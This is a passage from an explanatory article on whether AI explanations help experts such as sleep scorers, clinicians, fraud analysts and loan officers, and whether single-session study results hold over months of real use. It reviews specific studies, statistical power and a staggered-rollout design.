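| AI alone on the same recordings (F1) | 0.74 and 0.75 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| Median minutes, AI from the start | 18 | 36 |
| Median minutes, AI as quality check | 38 | 66 |

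The F1 score combines recall, the share of true arousals that a scorer marks, and precision, the share of the scorer's marks that are true arousals.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Explanations raised every rating in the table, but accuracy rose only when the AI served as a quality check. Kraft and colleagues report a 30% improvement in that role, but they divided each team's score by the score the AI got alone on the same recording. The undivided scores rose by about 13%. All eight scorers saw the same recording in each condition, so both the patient and the explanations changed between conditions. The AI alone did worse on both recordings that came with explanations, which makes it easier for a team to come close to its score. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio may reflect trust or compliance and doesn't guarantee greater accuracy.

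The scorers said that explanations made the AI easier to check, but the work took about twice as long with them. One scorer said the work went much faster with explanations. This was true when the AI helped from the start, but the same scorer took about twice as long with explanations when the AI served as a quality check. The instructions required participants to engage with the explanations, and some sped up once they knew the explanations, so the difference might shrink with practice. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, although their arousal counts were closer to the reference when they scored alone first.

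Whether the scorers' trust in the AI was justified depends on which annotations are treated as correct. The F1 scores in the table use the annotations the AI was trained on. On the two recordings that the scorers first marked alone, they averaged 0.42 before the AI's quality check and 0.56 after it, while the AI alone scored 0.70. By this standard, they were right to trust the AI more than themselves. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the scorers' unaided marks and the original annotations. Against that consensus, the scorers averaged 0.57 both before and after the AI's help. The AI alone scored 0.51, because it found 73 of the 76 consensus arousals but also made 137 marks that were not in the consensus.

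The first standard favours the AI, and the second favours the scorers because it comes largely from their own work. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (average kappa 0.12). Researchers who use mazes or arithmetic don't face this problem because those tasks have known correct answers. In medicine, "accuracy" often means agreement with particular experts, as it did for the antidepressants, so AI advice can raise it by leading everyone to adopt the habits of whoever labelled the training data.

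Kraft and colleagues see misplaced trust in one scorer, who said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Alone, this scorer found 56 of the 76 consensus arousals and made 156 false marks. With the AI's help, the scorer found 75 and made 236 false marks, and the F1 score stayed at 0.39, the lowest of the group. In the session where scorers had the black-box AI from the start, the same scorer reviewed only its suggestions and finished in five minutes. The scorer's count was the closest to the training standard of anyone's in that session, because the AI did well on that patient. Someone who saw only this session might have credited the scorer's judgment, although the scorer had done little except accept suggestions.

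The ratings may also be high because people who feared that AI would replace them had declined to take part, and because a moderator watched every session by screen-sharing, which makes criticism awkward.

### Ratings and performance side by side

The studies of explanations for clinicians give a mixed answer to whether ratings and performance move together:

| Study | Participants | Ratings with explanations | Performance with explanations |
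| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists | No significant change in confidence or usefulness | No significant change with right advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 222 physicians | Higher quality ratings from non-radiologists | Higher for non-radiologists, not significantly for radiologists |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | Higher trust and confidence | Not among the listed gains |
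| Kraft and colleagues | 8 sleep scorers | Higher on trust, usefulness and ease | Higher only as a quality check, with different patients |

In the X-ray study, where the advice was always right, ratings and performance rose together. Among sleep scorers, ratings rose in every case but performance rose only in some. In the antidepressant study, participants rated right advice only slightly more useful than wrong advice (3.52 versus 3.40 out of 5). These results resemble those from lay people, whose ratings also did not show which display would help them most.

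Experts may not know that an explanation has influenced them. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the X-ray than with ones based on typical examples. The kind of explanation affected the radiologists' trust and reliance largely without their noticing. Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway.

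### Specialty, seniority and knowledge of AI

"Expert" can mean trained in the task, experienced in the profession or familiar with AI, and these have different effects. In the X-ray study, radiologists had about twice the other doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis, while years of professional experience made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for specialty. Researchers who group participants by age or rank may therefore miss differences between specialties.

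Knowledge of AI had opposite effects in the two larger studies. Doctors who said they knew more about AI diagnosed X-rays more accurately, while clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning chose worse antidepressants. Both groups were more confident than their less knowledgeable peers. The results may differ because the X-ray advice was always right, so greater willingness to follow it would have improved accuracy, whereas the clinicians familiar with machine learning mostly ignored antidepressant advice that was right two times out of three. Both studies relied on self-reported knowledge, so some of the link with confidence may exist only because confident people rate their own knowledge highly.

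One sleep scorer thought that getting AI help from the start was easier for experienced people but tempting for newcomers. Kraft and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no newcomers. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* included physicians at three levels of seniority, but only five of its 22 participants were interns. Half the participants saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and half didn't, which left two or three interns in each group, so one unusually good intern could change the result for interns.

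### What 20 participants can show

Suppose a hospital recruits 20 doctors and gives ten of them explanations. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the difference must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 1.25 standard deviations,

or about 1.3 after a correction for small samples. In the beer-review experiment, one standard deviation was about seven points of accuracy, so the hospital could reliably detect only a gain of nine points or more. The explanations tested on dermatologists and neurosurgeons gave gains of 2.8 and 0.8 points. If every doctor works both with and without explanations, the detectable gain falls to about five points, assuming that the doctors' two scores correlate at 0.5.

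A significant result from such a small study can also mislead. With ten doctors in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it almost fivefold or more. Small studies with experts are therefore better for ruling out very large benefits and finding unexpected problems, such as the scorer who checked only what the AI had marked.

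Giving each doctor more cases makes each doctor's score more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of doctors in the sample. The cases are a sample too. Jacobs and colleagues used five patient descriptions, changing names and ages when they repeated them, and Gaube and colleagues analysed six X-rays, one of which was much harder than the rest. Gaube and colleagues' results could differ with six other X-rays, even with thousands of participants.

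### What written cases leave out

Written cases let researchers show every doctor the same patient, include wrong advice without hurting anyone, and control how often the advice is wrong. In the study of diagnosis lists, the AI's list left out the right diagnosis in half of the 16 cases, which gave the researchers equal numbers of cases for studying each kind of reliance error.

But the descriptions in that study contained only the patient's history and vital signs. An intensive-care doctor who gets an unexpected alarm can examine the patient, and many doctors would ask a colleague. Kraft and colleagues cite Amarasinghe and colleagues, who found that including realistic options, such as passing a decision to a senior expert, can fundamentally change conclusions about whether explanations are useful. A study that offers only a list of drugs may count a doctor as over-relying on the AI when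 in practice she would have ordered a test.

Some designs come closer to practice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and proposed a plan before and after AI assistance. Half the videos showed a white man and half a Black woman, to look for bias in the physicians' responses. A video conveys more than a paragraph could, but the study covered only one complaint, and doctors may use AI differently for a rash or a chronic illness. Kraft and colleagues used real recordings but also simplified the work by stopping at 1 a.m. and not asking what had caused each arousal.

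### One protocol for both groups

These studies differ in more than their participants, so comparing them cannot show how much expertise matters. That would require giving experts and lay people the same cases, advice and explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason came close by using the same procedure for lay people and doctors, but the lay people answered science questions while the doctors diagnosed patients.

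Loans would suit the purpose, because lay people can understand an application after a short introduction. Each participant would judge old loans with known outcomes, half with only the model's advice and half with an explanation as well. The researcher would assign loans to conditions at random for each person, which avoids the problem with the sleep recordings. The advice should sometimes be wrong in ways that a loan officer could recognise, such as misjudging a fisherman's seasonal income, and sometimes in ways that nobody could recognise. One condition could use free text from a current language model, because Jacobs, Gaube and Kraft tested feature lists, fixed rules, marks and charts, and experts may find a fluent paragraph harder to check.

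The main result would be the gain from explanations among officers minus the gain among lay people, for accuracy, d′ and time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two gains, the study would need about 98 people in each group, again assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores. Since lay people are cheaper to recruit, the researcher could use 400 of them and would then need only about 56 officers. That is more than most small clinical studies have, but several banks together could supply that many officers.

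Loan officers and lay people should also both judge some beer reviews with AI advice, since the officers have no special knowledge of beer. If officers used explanations better than lay people for loans but equally well for beer, the reason would probably be their knowledge of lending. If they used explanations differently from lay people on both tasks, the researcher should look at habits they bring from work, such as trusting a system because their employer chose it.

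## Do results from one session hold in months of real use?

A loan officer who used the model every day would form new habits that an hour-long study can't observe. Researchers who defend single sessions reply that no other design isolates causes so cheaply. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, which lets the researcher control its mistakes completely.

Critics doubt that effects found in a single session last. In her first hour, the officer may study the bar chart because it is new and work harder than usual because a researcher is watching. Her opinion of the model rests on the first few outputs she sees. By the sixth month, the effect of the explanation could have shrunk, grown or reversed.

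### What can change after the first session

Trust changes as people see a system succeed and fail. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes a game in which participants could take financial advice from an AI. Adoption fell sharply after a single failure, though people who got explanations remained more willing to use the AI than people who got none. A study that stops soon after the failure can't show whether participants would have returned to the AI a week later, but one that collected weekly trust ratings would.

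*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis by Patricia Kahr of Eindhoven University of Technology, found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, sometimes inappropriately. It also found that trust and reliance followed different paths over time, so the bank would have to track RAIR and RSR each week as well as trust. To do this, it could ask officers to record their own answers before seeing the AI's advice on a few files a week.

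People may also stop reading explanations. Warren and colleagues measured how often participants in their fact-checking study used the explanations, and found that use was weakly correlated with trust (r = 0.26). Counting use every week would show whether it declines. Suppose explanations lead an officer to reject 10 more of every 100 wrong outputs, but only when she opens them. If she opens 90% of them in the first week, she rejects nine more wrong outputs per 100. If she opens 15% in the twelfth week, she rejects only 1.5 more. A log can show this decline only if she has to click to see each explanation, because it can't show whether she reads a chart that is always on the screen.

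People also learn the task. *The Confidence Equation*, from the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes an experiment in which participants made credit estimates over 30 rounds in three sessions. Their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions, and their accuracy improved. This learning makes reliance harder to measure because it leaves fewer disagreements. In the earlier example, an officer and a model disagreed on 34 of 100 loans, and only 12 of those counted towards RSR. If half the disagreements disappeared, RSR would rest on about six loans. If the officer had also learned to make the model's mistakes, those loans would no longer count, because she and the model would both be wrong from the start.

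An unaided test, in which a loan officer judges old loans without the model, shows what she has learned. It would also detect a loss of skill. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 hospital clinicians about an AI alert, and several feared that over-reliance could erode their abilities. To measure such a loss, researchers need to test people before they start using the system and again months later, and give the same two tests to colleagues who work without it.

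### Twenty criminal cases in a row

In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr's group tracked trust as participants estimated jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The group varied whether the AI was accurate and whether its explanations were human-like. Participants trusted the accurate AI significantly more, and their trust ratings of it rose significantly over the 20 cases. Their reliance on it didn't decline. Human-like explanations had no overall effect on trust, but they raised trust in the accurate AI.

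In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated each jail sentence alone before they saw the AI's advice. Human-like explanations increased reliance more than abstract ones, but only when the AI was accurate. Trust in earlier rounds correlated with both trust and reliance in later ones, and earlier reliance correlated with later trust. This fits Sheridan's suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on, although a correlation can't prove it. A replication gave comparable results.

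Both experiments compared one style of explanation with another. Neither seems to have had a group without explanations, so they can't show whether explanations are better than none. Twenty repeated decisions are also too few to represent months of use, since a busy loan officer could get through that many files in half a day.

The thesis also includes a study of delivery planning with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Across its studies, people didn't always adapt well when the AI's performance changed. Some first experiences anchored their behaviour, so they temporarily relied on the AI too much or too little. This supports the criticism of single-session studies, which measure people while their first impressions are fresh.

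*Missing Pieces* (2024) comes closer to real working conditions. It tracked the trust of 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food in their own cars, as they used an AI tool that recommended work schedules. It compared ways of presenting uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the effects of explanations last, but researchers could use the same method to study that.

Months of everyday use may teach people very little about when to trust an AI assistant if they never find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with conversational assistants. Participants adjusted to an assistant's record only when the researchers told them the right answers. Otherwise, an assistant with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one that had got everything wrong.

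### Fraud analysts, tested twice

Some researchers try to make a short experiment more realistic instead of longer. For *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues recruited three professional fraud analysts who already used the system under study. In that system, a model scores each payment to an online retailer for fraud risk. The system approves the safest payments, rejects the riskiest, and sends the rest to analysts for review.

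The analysts judged 200 real payments from the records alone, then 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. These were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts and changed the design to match their job. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions showed fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

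The researchers also measured what mistakes cost the retailer:

regret = (0.8 × value of good payments blocked + 3 × value of fraud let through) / (4 × value of all good payments)

The researchers chose the weights from sales data and conversations with the analysts. Blocking a good $100 payment costs an expected $80, because some customers pay another way but a few never return. Letting through a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300. Accepting a good one is worth $400, because the customer is likely to buy again.

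| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Records and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
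| With random features | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The model's score made analysts less accurate in the first study, in 2021, but more accurate in 2022. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because 15% of payments are fraudulent. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the table. Regret hardly changed with the score, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

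In both studies, analysts were slowest with the records alone, and no explanation made their decisions significantly more correct than the score alone did. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier study found a significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant gain over the score alone.

The second study found no benefit, but with only about 75 fraudulent payments in each condition, it doesn't rule out harm. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but the retailer would care about a loss of that size.

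Ratings again did not match performance. Analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone, although LIME had the highest regret. LIME had been the least popular of the three methods in the first study, but the questions differed between the studies. Confidence also rose from stage to stage in the second study, so some of it may have come from practice.

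Because the stages came in a fixed order, practice could also explain part of the speed gained from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts learned to ignore explanations, because they were quicker with random features near the end than with SHAP, which came first. But the decision times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 1.2% with random features, which adds about 19 seconds to the SHAP average and 7 seconds to the random-feature average. This 12-second difference accounts for the whole 11-second gap between the two averages.

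The interviews are better evidence that people stop reading explanations. One analyst said that if an explanation didn't make sense, they would stop using the explanations and work much faster. Another read and double-checked them, but expected to speed up after coming to trust them. The two analysts would probably differ even more after six months. The interviews also showed that analysts receive regular feedback at work on their performance and on specific mistakes. Neither experiment reproduced this feedback, which might teach analysts to use explanations better.

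### Sepsis alerts in daily use

Hospitals have used some AI systems long enough for researchers to study users' established habits. Several of these systems warn of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. A nurse monitors the app on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about patients at high risk of sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the two and a half years of the project, during which an anthropologist conducted 27 interviews and observed clinical work for more than 30 hours.

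*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinical leaders gave explanations low priority and preferred better predictions. Sepsis has many causes, but treatment is largely the same for all of them. The project team tried to earn trust through documentation, tests on the hospital's own patients and close work with staff. The project shows that a hospital can adopt a system without relying on explanations. It didn't compare clinicians with and without them, so it doesn't show that explanations would have been useless.

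If the tablet showed a chart of the model's reasons, the nurse would see it, but the doctor who decides on treatment would hear only what the nurse passed on by phone. Researchers would learn nothing about the doctor from a log of opened charts. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 15 frontline staff about how Sepsis Watch fitted into their work. Interviews like these can reveal such gaps before anyone designs an experiment.

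TREWS, the alert that Henry and colleagues studied, did include an explanation, which listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important ones. The 13 doctors and seven nurses in the study had used the system for at least six months. They had little time to look at features such as the stars, and they didn't think understanding the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions. Some wrongly believed that the system only checked whether measurements passed fixed limits, but they used it anyway. Participants came to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, and because colleagues and validation studies supported it.

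When Tonekaboni and colleagues asked doctors to imagine an alarm, the doctors wanted to know which features had triggered it. The clinicians in this study received real alarms and seldom had time to look at the features. The hospitals and systems differed, so the contrast isn't proof, but it suggests people may ask for explanations before they use a system and rely on other evidence once they know it. The study had no group without stars, so we don't know whether the stars improved any decisions.

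Clinicians also evidently kept paying attention to TREWS. Over two years at five hospitals, it issued 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of them. However, a doctor can evaluate an alert without looking at the stars that explain it, so this figure measures use of the system, not of its explanations.

Field studies can also measure outcomes that experiments with written cases can't. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compared care at two emergency departments before and after they introduced a prediction model. Compliance with recommended treatment was 5 percentage points higher afterwards, and the in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 points lower. Other changes over that period could have contributed, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

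### Why field data are hard to interpret

Often, nobody knows whether the AI was right. Sepsis has no single accepted definition, and experts who review the same patients often disagree. A sepsis alert can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. If a doctor treats a patient early because of the alert and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

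Researchers can reduce this problem with a silent period, which Sendak and colleagues include among their steps for introducing a model. The model runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its outputs, so its alerts can't affect care. A bank could also mix old loans with known outcomes into its officers' files.

Systems also change during a study. The first version of the Sepsis Watch app could hide a patient for 12 hours, while the second kept every patient visible. The TREWS team refined its model and workflow while only the emergency department was using it. If reliance rises after such changes, researchers can't tell whether the cause was a change in the people or in the system. They can at least record every version and release updates to everyone on the same day.

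People who dislike a system may stop using it and drop out of the data. Henry and colleagues, for example, invited only people who had used TREWS for at least six months, which left out anyone who had quit sooner. Suppose 100 loan officers start using a model and rate their trust in it at 3.0 on average. If 40 of them, whose ratings average 2.25, stop using it, the remaining 60 average 3.5. Average trust seems to have risen by half a point, although nobody changed their mind. Researchers should compare each person's ratings with that person's earlier ones, and keep counting the decisions of officers who no longer use the model.

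### A rollout that keeps a comparison group

A before-and-after study has no comparison group in the second period, and the fraud experiments had the same weakness because every analyst went through the stages in the same order. In a staggered rollout, groups get the explanations on different dates, chosen at random. Managers accept this design more easily because everyone gets the explanations eventually, but for months some people still work without them and can serve as a comparison. The hospital that used TREWS introduced it in the emergency department in November 2017 and in the other units in March 2018. It staged the rollout to check and refine the system and did not choose the order at random, so the other units were not an equivalent comparison group.

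Suppose the bank has 100 officers in 20 branches. It randomly assigns the branches to five groups, each with four branches and 20 officers. All officers see the model's advice throughout, and the table shows how long each group has had explanations.

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 | Weeks 21–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | 1st month | 2nd month | 3rd month | 4th month | 5th month |
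| B | none | none | 1st month | 2nd month | 3rd month | 4th month |
| C | none | none | none | 1st month | 2nd month | 3rd month |
| D | none | none | none | none | 1st month | 2nd month |
| E | none | none | none | none | none | none |

Group E gets explanations in week 25. Without this delay, the bank would have nobody to compare with group A in its fifth month. The bank assigns whole branches to groups because officers who share an office would look at each other's screens.

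In each four-week period, every officer judges 20 old loans with known outcomes, mixed in with her normal files. She also rates her trust once a week, and the system logs each explanation she opens. The share of old loans judged correctly might develop like this:

| Weeks | Group A | Group E | Lead of group A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| 5–8 | 82% | 76% | 6 |
| 9–12 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
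| 13–16 | 81% | 79% | 2 |
| 17–20 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 21–24 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A study that ended after week 8 would find that explanations add six points. A before-and-after study of group A would also find a six-point gain after 24 weeks, even though the officers without explanations improved just as much.

The lead could disappear for two reasons. Group A may have stopped reading the explanations, which the log would show, or the explanations may have taught group A in a month what the others learned more slowly from experience. If the gain comes from novelty, group D should also jump by about six points when it gets explanations in week 17. If explanations only speed up learning, group D should gain little, because its officers will already have used the model for four months. Quicker learning would still be useful if the bank often hires new officers.

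With 400 answers from each group in each period, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly six points between two groups. Officers in the same branch tend to make similar decisions, which widens that margin. The bank could compare group A with all four waiting groups in weeks 5 to 8, but for the later months it would need more branches, or other banks that follow the same timetable.

This timetable can't show whether the model weakens officers' skills, because all five groups use it from the start. To find out, the bank would have to stagger the introduction of the model itself and test every group without it, once before the first group starts using it and again before the last group does.
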